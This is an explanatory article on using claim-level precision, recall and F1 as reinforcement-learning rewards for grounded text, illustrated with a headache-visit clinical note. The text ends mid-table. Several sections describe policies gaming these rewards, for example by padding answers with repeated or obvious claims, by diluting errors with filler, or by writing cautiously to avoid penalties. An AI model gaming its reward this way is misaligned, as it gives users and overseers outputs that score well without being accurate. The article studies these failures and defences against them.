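# Claim-level precision and recall as reinforcement-learning rewards for factual grounding

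## Claims, sources and training by reward

Claim-level precision and recall measure how closely a generated text keeps to its source material. To compute them, one splits the text into short statements and checks each against the material. Precision is the share of the text's statements that the material supports. Recall is the share of the important statements that the text includes. Researchers first used such measures to evaluate language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and later to train them. In training, the two numbers can be combined into a single score called F1. The model writes a text, and an algorithm uses the text's score to adjust the model so that high-scoring texts become more likely.

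A text's *source* is the material it must be based on, such as a recorded conversation, a document or a set of retrieved web pages. Language models make two kinds of errors when writing from a source. They add claims it does not support, and they leave out important information.

AI-drafted medical notes can both omit information and invent it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe, software that listens to a clinic visit and drafts the note. The physicians checked 356 drafts and found omissions in 18% and invented information in 11.5%. Another 9.3% garbled or misattributed something from the visit; one listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own. About one draft in twenty contained an error that could do serious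 harm if nobody corrected it. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the physicians were volunteers rating drafts from their own visits, and the software dates from the summer of 2024.

According to the review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues found much lower error rates in a larger sample. Across 12,999 clinician-annotated sentences, the rate was 1.47% for hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in the source) and 3.45% for omissions. These rates are lower partly because Asgari's team counted sentences, while the Davis physicians counted whole notes. If hallucinations occurred independently, an eight-sentence note would have about an 11% chance of containing at least one. Omissions were more common than hallucinations in both studies, and a check that looks only for false statements misses all of them.

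### One visit, ten claims

A short visit to a doctor can serve as an example. "What brings you in?" the doctor asks. "A headache," the patient says. "I've had it for three days. It's on the left side, and bright light makes it worse." The doctor asks about nausea. "Yes, some," she says. "I'm taking ibuprofen, but it doesn't help. My mother had migraines. I didn't want to drive, so I came by bus." The doctor examines her and says, "This is a migraine. I'm prescribing sumatriptan. If your neck gets stiff, go to the emergency department."

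A *claim*, also called an atomic claim or atomic fact, is a short statement that carries one piece of information and that a reader can check alone. The claims that a complete text should cover are the *reference claims*. For this visit there are ten:

1. The patient has had a headache for three days.
2. The headache is on the left side.
3. Bright light makes the headache worse.
4. The patient has some nausea.
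5. The patient takes ibuprofen.
6. Ibuprofen does not help.
7. The patient's mother had migraines.
8. The doctor diagnosed migraine.
9. The doctor prescribed sumatriptan.
10. The patient should go to the emergency department if her neck gets stiff.

The bus is missing from the list because it has no bearing on her care. Now suppose a model writes this note:

> The patient has had a headache for three days. It is on the left side and gets worse in bright light. She takes ibuprofen. She has no drug allergies. She came to the visit by bus. The doctor diagnosed migraine and prescribed sumatriptan.

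The note contains eight claims.

| Claim in the note | Does the dialogue support it? | Reference claim covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headache for three days | Yes | 1 |
| Headache on the left side | Yes | 2 |
| Worse in bright light | Yes | 3 |
| Takes ibuprofen | Yes | 5 |
| No drug allergies | No | none |
| Came by bus | Yes | none |
| Doctor diagnosed migraine | Yes | 8 |
| Doctor prescribed sumatriptan | Yes | 9 |

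Seven of the eight claims have support, and the note covers six of the ten reference claims. It leaves out the nausea, the failure of the ibuprofen, the mother's migraines and the emergency instruction. So:

*Claim precision* = supported claims in the note / all claims in the note = 7/8 = 0.875

*Claim recall* = reference claims covered / all reference claims = 6/10 = 0.60

*Claim F1* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 1.05 / 1.475 = 0.712

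Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, use these definitions for notes on doctor-patient conversations. To measure precision, they look for each of the note's claims in the dialogue; to measure recall, they look for each reference claim in the note. This is why the bus counts towards precision but not recall.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A note consisting only of "The patient has had a headache for three days" would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. Its F1 would be only 0.18, compared with an ordinary average of 0.55.

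The technical term for support is *entailment*. A text entails a claim when anyone who accepts the text must accept the claim. The dialogue entails that the headache is on the left side and contradicts the claim that it is on the right. It contains nothing about drug allergies, so a claim about them is unsupported and lowers precision as much as a contradicted claim does. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) calls a sentence fabricated when the document neither implies nor contradicts it and outside knowledge doesn't support it either. The definition includes outside knowledge because some inferences depend on it. Anyone who knows English can infer from the dialogue that "the headache has lasted more than two days", but inferring that "she is taking a drug that can irritate the stomach" also requires knowing something about ibuprofen, and people disagree about whether that still counts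 as support. In training, a *verifier*, usually another language model, judges whether a claim is supported.

### Grounded is not the same as true

*Grounding* is the support that a text's claims have in its source, which is separate from whether they are true. The note's one unsupported claim, that the patient has no drug allergies, may well be true, but it is still ungrounded. If she misremembered and her headache actually began five days ago, the note's "three days" is false even though it is grounded.

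Researchers have long disagreed about whether a true but ungrounded addition is a fault. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article, about a candidate for mayor of London, never gave the year of the election, but the journalist's own summary and a model's both correctly gave it as 2016. Maynez and colleagues argued that such additions are acceptable if they are correct and make the summary better. In their data, however, more than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the material brought in from outside the article was wrong. That error rate has probably fallen since 2020, because the better-trained models in the study already had a larger share of true additions. Under a score based on claim precision, "2016" would count as an error despite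 being true. That seems right for a medical record, which should contain what happened in the visit, but it is harder to defend for a news summary.

Some evaluations judge where a claim came from separately from whether it is correct. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), models describe a place from a written brief, and judges assess each claim on both questions. One claim gave the wrong number of restaurants, although the brief recorded 79. Another correctly named the neighbourhood, whose name was not in the brief. Claim precision would count both as unsupported, even though the first is a misreading of the brief and the second is correct general knowledge.

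The opposite failure, a claim that matches a bad source, is more worrying for texts built on web pages, since even a model with perfect grounding is only as reliable as its sources. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the "Citation-Alignment Fallacy" in *DREAM*, where they point out that every citation in a research report can be accurate while the report is wrong or out of date. When they planted factual errors in reports, the scores of existing benchmarks barely changed.

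### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task and scoring the results. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that gives every possible text a probability. Given the headache dialogue, the policy writes several complete notes, which differ slightly because it chooses words partly by chance. A scoring procedure gives each note a number, the *reward*. The algorithm then changes the policy so that notes like the higher-scoring ones become more probable and notes like the lower-scoring ones less probable, and repeats the process with another dialogue.

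In training by reward, no one shows the model a correct note. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, contrasts this with imitation, where training raises the probability of text someone else wrote and the model can at best match that writer. With a reward, the model is limited instead by what the scoring procedure can recognise as good.

Training therefore depends on how the score is computed. In mathematics a program can compare the model's answer with the known result, and in coding it can run the model's code against tests. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that these checks are accurate and take little computation, and that no comparable check exists for long factual texts. To check a page about a lawyer's career, someone has to read it, find evidence and judge each statement, and any of these steps can fail. Automation makes this work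 possible, but the results are still inexact. Automated checking can also be slow. VeriScore, an evaluator that looks up each claim on the web, needed about two minutes per response before Chen and colleagues rebuilt it to take under five seconds, and training requires thousands of scores. A fixed source, such as the headache dialogue, removes the need to search, but the evaluator still has to read the text and judge its claims.

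ROUGE, an older score introduced in 2004, takes almost no compute. It counts the words and word sequences that a generated text shares with a reference text, usually written by a person. But changing "left" to "right" in the headache note leaves 42 of its 43 words the same, so the overlap hardly drops even though the note now puts the pain on the wrong side. A correct paraphrase in different words, however, loses points.

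In two studies, ROUGE agreed poorly with human judgments of correctness and completeness. For *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), annotators labelled 200 short answers as correct or incorrect. ROUGE's agreement with them was 0.142, compared with 0.723 for a language model acting as judge. In *DocLens*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked medical experts to rate the completeness of clinical notes. For the section containing the diagnosis and treatment plan, the experts' scores had a rank correlation of 0.732 with claim recall and −0.389 with ROUGE, so ROUGE tended to give less complete notes higher scores.

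Both comparisons somewhat overstate the winning method's advantage, because the researchers deliberately used cases where the two methods disagreed. Xie and colleagues report that their metrics agreed on most pairs of notes. ROUGE may therefore do less harm in a quick ranking of systems than these figures suggest. A metric's errors matter more in training, which pushes a model towards whatever scores well, including texts whose scores don't reflect their quality.

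### From yardstick to reward

Claim-by-claim scoring started as a way of evaluating text. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split chatbot-written biographies into atomic facts and reported the percentage that Wikipedia supported. They scored facts rather than sentences because one sentence can contain both supported and unsupported facts, as 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did. ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 facts each, and its biographies scored 58%. FActScore measures only precision, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score higher by stating fewer facts.

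In DocLens, Xie and colleagues added recall for medical texts by splitting a human-written note into claims and counting how many the generated note entailed. They also measured "claim precision" against the human-written note, and measured support in the conversation separately. Jhaveri and colleagues replaced the human-written note with the conversation as the only source and used the resulting F1 as the training reward. Outside medicine, *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) combines precision and coverage in the same way to train customer-support agents, on the grounds that rewarding precision alone gives a model no incentive to supply missing information.

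Using a metric as a training reward changes what one can conclude from it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that a reward learned from human preferences is at best a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Claim F1 is also a proxy. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without the improvement the reward was meant to measure. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats two standard examples. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its cameras, and a racing program circles to collect points and never finishes the race.

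This does not require intent on the model's part. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain it through Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward and quality tend to rise together early in training. Under stronger optimization pressure, the policy moves towards kinds of text that the scoring procedure scores inaccurately, and reward can then rise while quality falls. This can happen even in mathematics, where a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns the same reward as a proper solution. The problem may not be visible in the training score alone. In one of Verma's runs, the score held steady at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

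Claim F1 is an imperfect proxy for a note's quality even before any training, because it gives every reference claim the same weight. In the headache example, a second note that included the emergency instruction but left out the side of the headache would also score 0.712, though a doctor would prefer it to the first.

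## Splitting a text into claims

Scoring the headache note starts with splitting its six sentences into eight claims. In training, a language model called the *extractor* does this, following written instructions and a few worked examples.

FActScore has the simplest procedure, and several later systems modify it. Lage and Ostermann (2025) describe the steps in *OpenFActScore*, a version that runs on freely available models. A program cuts the text into sentences. For each sentence, it finds similar sentences that people have already split into facts and puts them in the prompt as examples. The extractor then lists the facts in the new sentence without seeing the rest of the text.

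Pronouns are the first difficulty. An extractor that sees only the sentence "It is on the left side and gets worse in bright light" can only produce the claims "It is on the left side" and "It gets worse in bright light". A verifier that receives only the second claim can't determine what "it" refers to. FActScore can tolerate this because it checks each biography against one person's Wikipedia article. Most other uses require the extractor to replace the pronoun, as in "The headache gets worse in bright light", so it has to see the preceding sentence.

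Splitting conditional sentences causes worse errors, because a correct sentence can produce unsupported claims that lower the score. Suppose the note had included the doctor's warning: "If her neck gets stiff, she should go to the emergency department." An extractor that splits at every clause might return "Her neck is stiff", which the dialogue doesn't support, and "She should go to the emergency department", which is wrong without the condition. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) found this kind of error when they applied FActScore's instructions to medical answers. One answer said that a specialist might be needed if certain tests were rare or uncommon, and the extractor produced "The tests are rare" and "The tests are uncommon".

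Some sentences, such as greetings, questions and expressions of sympathy, contain nothing to check. If the extractor is instructed to list facts from every sentence, it produces them for these sentences too. For example, it extracted "The question is considered cute" from a reply that began "LOL cute question".

### How small is a claim?

Defining a claim as "one piece of information" leaves open how finely to split a text. *CLATTER* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a claim is atomic if it can't be split into smaller factual units that are separately true or false. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) draws on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism and splits a text until each claim states one property of one thing or one relation between two things. Splitting this finely can produce nonsense. A worked example in *CLATTER* splits "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped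 doors" into five claims, including "the doors are paint".

The first sentence of the headache note, "The patient has had a headache for three days", can count as one claim, since the duration only describes the headache. It can also be split into two claims, "The patient has a headache" and "The headache has lasted three days", since the first could be true and the second false. With the sentence split, the note has nine claims, eight of them supported, and its precision rises from 7/8 = 0.875 to 8/9 = 0.889 without any change to the text. If the note had wrongly said five days, its precision would be 6/8 = 0.75 with the sentence whole and 7/9 = 0.778 with it split.

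Splitting a text into smaller claims allows partial credit but can remove context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates this with a sentence giving France's population as 64.5 million, as of 2026 and excluding overseas departments. If the sentence counts as one claim, a wrong year means it earns no credit. If it is split into three, the claim "France has a population of 64.5 million" loses its date, and a verifier may compare it with a figure from another year. TriQua verifies the statement with its details attached, but counts the core and each detail separately. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, this gave scores closer to human ones than counting each full statement once. The gain was small, though. Scores from TriQua and two older systems, one using finer claims and one coarser, all correlated with the human scores at between about 0.86 and 0.91. Biographies are also an easy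 case, because they consist mostly of short, plain facts.

An unsplit claim can raise or lower the score, depending on the verifier. A verifier should reject the whole claim if any part is false, which gives the writer no credit for the true parts. But verifiers often accept partly false claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh evidence against the third, so that the verifier accepts the whole claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same pattern among its errors.

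### Four sets of rules

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, checks claims with Google searches instead of a fixed article, as *HalluLens* (2025) explains. It keeps FActScore's extraction instructions almost unchanged, but adds a step that rewrites each claim to replace vague references and another that discards claims irrelevant to the question.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that both additions were slow and that the second, the relevance check, was unreliable. Each claim needs further calls to a language model, and processing 100 claims one after another with GPT-4 took 35 minutes. In a test on five texts, the relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims, but 58% of the removed claims were relevant. SAFE also follows FActScore in extracting everything, including "3.2 is a number."

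VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. Each describes a single event or state, with the details, such as time and place, that identify it. The extractor receives the question, up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence, so it can resolve pronouns during extraction. It skips advice, opinion and fiction. It extracted about two claims per sentence from biographies and 0.03 from short stories. Three annotators preferred VeriScore's lists to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgments. That figure somewhat overstates VeriScore's advantage, because the annotators had to pick the list with the least unverifiable content, which is VeriScore's goal, and the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check.

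In DocLens, by contrast, Xie and colleagues instruct the extractor to cover all the factual information in a clinical note, one fact per claim, on the grounds that every detail in a medical record may matter. An earlier method for question answering extracted only three claims from each reference text. When checking citations, however, DocLens leaves each statement whole and tests whether the cited lines of the conversation support all of it.

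| Rules | What becomes a claim | Context used | What the rules discard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore | Every piece of information | The sentence alone | Nothing |
| SAFE | Every piece of information | A second step replaces vague references | Claims judged irrelevant |
| VeriScore | One event or state with its details | The question and neighbouring sentences | Advice, opinion, fiction |
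| DocLens | Every fact in a clinical note | The whole note | Nothing |

VeriScore's rule against extracting advice suits encyclopedic text better than medical text. The emergency instruction is advice, but it is probably the most important line of the headache visit. VeriScore might count it as a claim if the note reports it as an event ("The doctor told her to go...") but leave it out if the note states it as an instruction.

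### How much the choice moves the score

Huang and colleagues applied three sets of rules to the same 300 medical answers, which a language model had written by expanding doctors' replies on Reddit. MedScore, their own method, uses instructions and examples designed for medical advice and keeps conditions attached to claims. They then checked the claims against the doctor's original reply, against medical literature, and against GPT-4o's internal knowledge.

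| Rules | Claims per answer | Supported by the doctor's reply | Supported by the literature | True according to GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore | 28.6 | 80.9% | 45.3% | 32.0% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 93.4% | 63.0% | 70.5% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 94.4% | 65.2% | 81.9% |

With GPT-4o as the judge, the same answers score 32% or 82% depending on how they are split into claims. The spread is much smaller, about 13 points, when the source is the doctor's reply. One reason is that the reply supports odd claims such as "I spoke to your doctor", which no textbook can confirm. Bad extraction should therefore distort a reward for clinical notes less than a reward for answers checked on the web, although a 13-point spread is still large.

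VeriScore's high percentages don't reflect how much it leaves out. It found no claims in 44 of the 300 answers, and the averages exclude those answers. When two annotators examined three answers in detail, they judged 9 of VeriScore's 10 claims valid, 28 of MedScore's 39 and 14 of FActScore's 75. The sample is tiny, and the error categories are the ones MedScore's instructions were written to avoid. Still, a larger share of VeriScore's claims were valid, but it produced only about a third as many valid claims as MedScore.

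Model rankings are much more stable than scores. Lage and Ostermann compared three combinations of extractor and verifier on biographies written by ten language models. GPT-4 scored 73.1, 59.9 and 50.1, but the first and third combinations ranked all ten models identically, and the second only swapped GPT-4 and ChatGPT at the top. The first two combinations used the same extractor, so the drop from 73.1 to 59.9 came entirely from the change of verifier. Extraction can therefore explain at most part of the full drop from 73.1 to 50.1.

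The extractor's mistakes seem to matter less than the rules it is given. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one that misstated the original text and 13 others that made no sense without their context. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 split passages. Correcting them changed the scores by only 0.006 on average across all 120. A capable extractor therefore mostly follows its instructions, although running it twice on the same text can still produce different lists of claims.

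### When the writer can change the count

A crude extractor can be adequate for a benchmark because it treats every model's text the same way. Training, however, compares several notes that one policy wrote from the same dialogue, and they may differ by only a claim or two. The headache note's 0.014 gain from splitting one sentence could determine which note the algorithm reinforces. Over many updates, the policy can also learn to use wording that yields more supported claims.

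The easiest way to raise precision is to repeat a supported claim. If the headache note restated five more times that the patient has a headache, and the extractor listed every restatement, 12 of its 13 claims would have support. Precision would rise from 0.875 to 0.923, even though the invented claim about allergies remained. A reward based on precision alone would increase by the full amount, but F1 would rise only from 0.712 to 0.727 because repetition does not improve recall.

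Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that obvious or repeated statements can inflate FActScore. They tuned two small models to write biographies full of such statements. GPT-2, a 2019 model that knows very little about most people, scored 82% with obvious statements, while the much stronger Mistral 7B scored 54% with normal biographies.

Their remedy, Core, sits between extraction and verification and selects which claims to count. It works in three steps:

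1. A small entailment model compares the claims with one another and with the sentences they came from.
2. Each claim gets a weight, −log P(claim | obvious facts), where the obvious facts are statements such as "this person exists" or "this person breathes". A claim that these facts make nearly certain has a weight near zero, and a surprising claim has a large one.
3. An optimiser picks the set of claims with the largest total weight, on the condition that no claim in the set entails another. It also limits how many claims may misstate their original sentence.

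In the headache note, "The headache has lasted three days" entails "The patient has a headache", so Core would keep only the first claim. The two ways of splitting that sentence would then give the same precision again, and Core would remove the five restatements.

Core lowered GPT-2's score from 82% to 0.7%, but lowered the score for Mistral's normal biographies only from 54.0% to 49.6%. In another test, Jiang and colleagues put errors into correct biographies and then padded them with filler. With enough padding, the corrupted versions scored higher than the clean ones on plain FActScore, but never with Core.

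When Huang and colleagues added Core to MedScore, it removed about 40% of the claims from the Reddit medical answers, discarding valid claims as readily as invalid ones. Jiang and colleagues tested Core on models tuned to be bland or repetitive, which is an easier test than a policy trained against Core itself. They acknowledge that other kinds of text could still receive undeserved scores.

### Baichuan-M3's weighted penalty

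*Baichuan-M3* (2026) builds similar protection into the training of a large medical model. The main reward is a task score between 0 and 1 for how well an answer meets a *rubric*, a checklist of points written for that question. Training on rubrics alone led the model to add ever rarer clinical details, and more of them were wrong, so the team added a penalty for claims that a search of medical sources refutes or leaves uncertain. This penalty has the same counting problem, although it targets truth rather than grounding.

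A simple penalty would be the fraction of claims that are bad. The team names two ways a policy can exploit it. In *redundancy-induced dilution*, the model adds many true but low-value statements, which lowers the fraction without removing the errors. In *penalty-induced conservatism*, it writes short, cautious answers and stops attempting difficult reasoning.

Against dilution, the program converts each claim into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning, groups claims whose vectors are close, and keeps one from each group. Each remaining claim gets a *saliency weight*, equal to its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. The factual term is then:

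*R_fact* = −(total weight of refuted and uncertain claims) / (total weight of all claims)

This stops paraphrases from counting twice but is less effective against filler that is different each time. A short sentence such as "She came to the visit by bus" is almost identical to the claim extracted from it, so its weight would be close to the maximum. The formula measures how closely a claim matches a sentence, which is only loosely related to clinical importance.

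Against conservatism, the team multiplies the factual term by a gate, λ, that depends on the task score:

*R* = *R_task* + λ(*R_task*) × *R_fact*

The gate is an S-shaped curve. It is below 0.01 at a task score of 0.75, exactly 0.5 at 0.85 and above 0.99 at 0.95, so errors barely reduce the reward until the model answers well. Because the curve is steep, a higher task score can lower the total reward, even with the same share of bad claims. If a fifth of an answer's claims, by weight, are bad, its total reward is about 0.785 at a task score of 0.80 but only about 0.715 at 0.90. By this formula, the total reward falls over some range of task scores around 0.85 whenever the bad share exceeds 8%. That probably affects only the more error-prone answers, since before this training about 8% of the model's claims were refuted or uncertain on average.

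The results are still good. Adding the factual term to training lowered the share of refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and the share of uncertain claims from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty without the gate reduced errors about as much but badly damaged the model's medical reasoning. However, the evaluation used a stricter version of the training pipeline, so it is not fully independent. Its error rates are also shares of all claims, so adding true filler to a response would lower them too.

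The training also used a weaker extractor than the evaluation. GPT-5 was too slow to run during training, so the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate it. The smaller model found 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found, and 46% of the claims it extracted were missing from GPT-5's list. The hand checks that found almost no errors may therefore provide little evidence about the accuracy of extractors fast enough to use in training.

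### Scoring sentences instead

One way to avoid these problems is to skip claim extraction. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, study a reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that the retrieved passages support. This reward needs only a verifier, and because the model wrote each sentence being scored, training can credit or penalise exactly those words. Another reward, Binary RAR, checks the whole response in one pass.

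Scoring whole sentences loses the partial credit that led Min and colleagues to split them. Five of the headache note's six sentences have support, a score of 0.83. If the model joined two of them into "She takes ibuprofen and has no drug allergies", the score would drop to four out of five, or 0.80, while claim precision would stay at 0.875. A model could also score higher by packing several invented claims into one long sentence, since three errors there would lower the score no more than one.

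Empty sentences are a problem here too. Pham and colleagues call a sentence *vacuous* if the verifier accepts it given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. On one set of questions, 21.5% of the sentences from an untrained 9-billion-parameter model were vacuous. Their method gives no credit to vacuous sentences or to ones copied from the passages, and it scores each remaining sentence separately instead of scoring the answer as a whole. Across four models and five sets of questions, it typically lowered the error rate in sentences the models wrote themselves by 38% and increased the number of supported sentences of that kind by 46%. An ordinary reward for each supported sentence, without the two exclusions, also lowered the typical error rate, but in nearly every setting the models copied more, wrote less or wrote emptier sentences. Most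 of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing which sentences get credit, and a claim-based reward could use the same tests.

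## Checking each claim against the source

A verifier receives a source and a claim and returns a yes-or-no verdict on whether the source supports the claim. Scoring the headache note takes 18 verdicts, eight on the note's claims for precision and ten on the reference claims for recall.

Many verifiers score a claim and then apply a cutoff. The small verifiers in *MiniCheck* (2024) accept a claim if its score exceeds 0.5. Given several documents, they score the claim against each one and keep the highest score, so at least one document must support the whole claim by itself.

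### Trained verifiers and prompted models

Trained verifiers are small models built only to check claims against a source. AlignScore, which has 355 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), was trained on data from seven language tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) explains that AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, or word pieces, and estimates the probability that each chunk supports a given sentence. It keeps the highest probability for each sentence and averages these to score the text.

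Labelled examples of real errors are scarce, so MiniCheck used GPT-4 to write artificial ones. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when read together. It then wrote one document containing both sentences and another missing one of them. Only the first document supports the claim, so a model trained on such pairs has to learn to combine evidence. The resulting 770-million-parameter verifier matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

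In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write a short explanation before each verdict. A version trained to answer directly did much worse, scoring little better than guessing.

The alternative is to give a large general model the source and the claim, and instruct it to answer yes or no. Jhaveri and colleagues use GPT-4o this way. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses Qwen3-32B, a freely available model, to compute Binary RAR. In 2026, several companies released decision models, which are general models that answer closed questions with a probability instead of text.

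### Accuracy in late 2026

The standard test, described in LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, combines 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. It scores verifiers by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing would score about 50%. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because 78% of the test's 29,320 claims are supported, so a verifier that accepted every claim would score 78%.

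The table combines results from Rao and colleagues, *HalluGuard* (2025), and *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). Hobbs and Hinson recorded the leaderboard as of 15 November 2026.

| Verifier | Kind | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlignScore | Trained | 70.4 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 75.9 |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | Trained | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Prompted | 77.6 |
| ThinknCheck | Trained, explains first | 78.1 |
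| nimble-v4-max | Decision model | 79.5 |
| GauntletScore | Combines three models | 79.5 |

The larger MiniCheck led an early version of this leaderboard, and the best score has risen by only two points since. Part of the reason may be errors in the human labels, which could keep even a perfect verifier well below 100. On one dataset, ExpertQA, the six leading systems all score between 59 and 61. When preparing their training data, Rao and colleagues dropped the examples where GPT-4o-mini's answer differed from the label, about 21% of the total, without determining which was correct.

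Small differences in the table mean little. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, report a confidence interval two points wide for its score. ThinknCheck had an advantage because it trained on the benchmark's development data. On SciFact, a separate set of scientific claims, ThinknCheck scored 64.7 and MiniCheck scored 50.0, which is no better than guessing.

Verifiers with similar overall scores can make different mistakes. On a sample of 2,992 claims, Hobbs and Hinson found that an unnamed frontier model scored 79.6 and two commercial decision models scored 78.7 and 77.8. The frontier model accepted about 80% of supported claims and rejected about 80% of unsupported ones. The decision models accepted 89% of supported claims but rejected only 67% of unsupported ones. If used as training rewards, the decision models would therefore let through more unsupported claims.

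### Typical mistakes

Errors are more common with long sources. One of the decision models scored 80.2 on documents under 200 words and 74.7 on those of 800 words or more, although the longer documents also come from a different mix of datasets. It missed unsupported claims most often in news summaries of several sentences, where typically a single detail is wrong. It caught only 21 of 57 of these. GauntletScore caught 33, often by reading one sentence at a time, which supports splitting a text before checking it. Splitting sentences further into atomic facts may not help, since MiniCheck's developers found that their verifier didn't need it.

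Some claims depend on several passages. In one of MiniCheck's examples, a speaker in an interview argues that airlines control neither the weather nor labour problems, and another agrees about the weather but not about labour problems. A summary reporting that experts disagree about both is wrong about the weather, and a verifier needs both speakers' statements to detect the error. In the headache visit, "The patient has some nausea" depends on both the doctor's question and the answer "Yes, some". If a chunk boundary fell between them, AlignScore would never check the claim against the two together.

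Verifiers are also weak at arithmetic. If a patient takes 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day, checking the claim "She takes 1,200 mg a day" requires multiplication. Rao and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into documents and claims, with half of the claims false. MiniCheck judged 51.3% of the claims correctly and ThinknCheck 52.2%. Adding scientific and arithmetic examples to ThinknCheck's training raised its accuracy only to 61.0%.

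Rewording a sentence with negation can lower its score even when the meaning stays the same. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) changed a sentence saying that someone mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day to say that the person did not realise the test was not on that day. Such rewordings often lowered MiniCheck's score. On scientific claims, errors involving negation or time made up about a third of ThinknCheck's errors.

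Many mistakes happen because the verifier relies on words shared by the claim and the source. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a simple classifier on surface features such as word overlap and used it to find examples where those features predict the wrong label. All six verifiers they tested did worse on these examples. Rao and colleagues saw the same shortcut when they trained ThinknCheck further by reinforcement learning. The verifier began accepting claims that reused the document's phrases, and its balanced accuracy fell from 78.1 to 74.2.

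### From verdict to score

Jhaveri and colleagues count each verdict as 1 or 0. A graded score uses the verifier's probability instead, as AlignScore does. Grading preserves information about doubtful claims, but it also rewards small changes of wording. Suppose the verifier gives "The headache is on the left side" a probability of 0.85 and gives 0.97 to a version closer to the patient's own words. The two versions are equally well grounded and get the same reward under a binary verdict, but the second gets a higher reward under grading.

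Chen, Asai and colleagues saw a related effect when they replaced Binary RAR's single yes-or-no verdict on a response with a rating from 0 to 10. The policy learned to write in styles that the verifier rated highly. They also tried a cutoff, giving a reward of 1 whenever the web evidence supported more than half of a response's claims, but this reward was still sensitive to style. Both experiments graded whole responses, so they are only indirect evidence about grading single claims.

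Raising the threshold makes the verifier reject more claims, both unsupported and supported. The LLM-AggreFact maintainers note that using a separate threshold for each dataset slightly improves results but helps frontier models little. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the rates of accepting unsupported claims and rejecting supported ones, though one error may matter more than the other in training.

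A reward can also require the source to support each claim, or only require that the source not contradict it. MiniCheck labels both contradicted claims and claims the document never mentions "unsupported", because contradictions are rare in its data. Binary RAR gives a response 1 unless the retrieved documents contradict it. The headache note would score 1 under this rule, since nobody in the visit mentioned allergies and so nothing contradicts the invented statement about them. That is unacceptable for a medical record, because a doctor might rely on the statement when prescribing.

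For texts checked on the web, a rule that counts a claim as wrong only when a source contradicts it is easier to defend, because a failed search doesn't show that a claim is false. But a policy can exploit this rule too. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicted, the policy wrote correct but less relevant statements, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, fell.

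### What errors do to the reward

Let *P* be a text's true claim precision, *a* the rate at which the verifier accepts supported claims and *b* the rate at which it accepts unsupported ones. Supported claims make up a share *P* of the text and contribute *aP* to the measured precision. Unsupported claims contribute *b*(1 − *P*). On average, then:

*Measured precision* = *aP* + *b*(1 − *P*) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*P*

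The slope, *a* − *b*, determines how much of a real improvement shows up in the reward. It equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so a balanced accuracy of 79.5% gives a slope of 0.59. Hobbs and Hinson's results for one decision model show that the slope also depends heavily on the material.

| Material | Supported claims accepted (*a*) | Unsupported claims accepted (*b*) | *a* − *b* |
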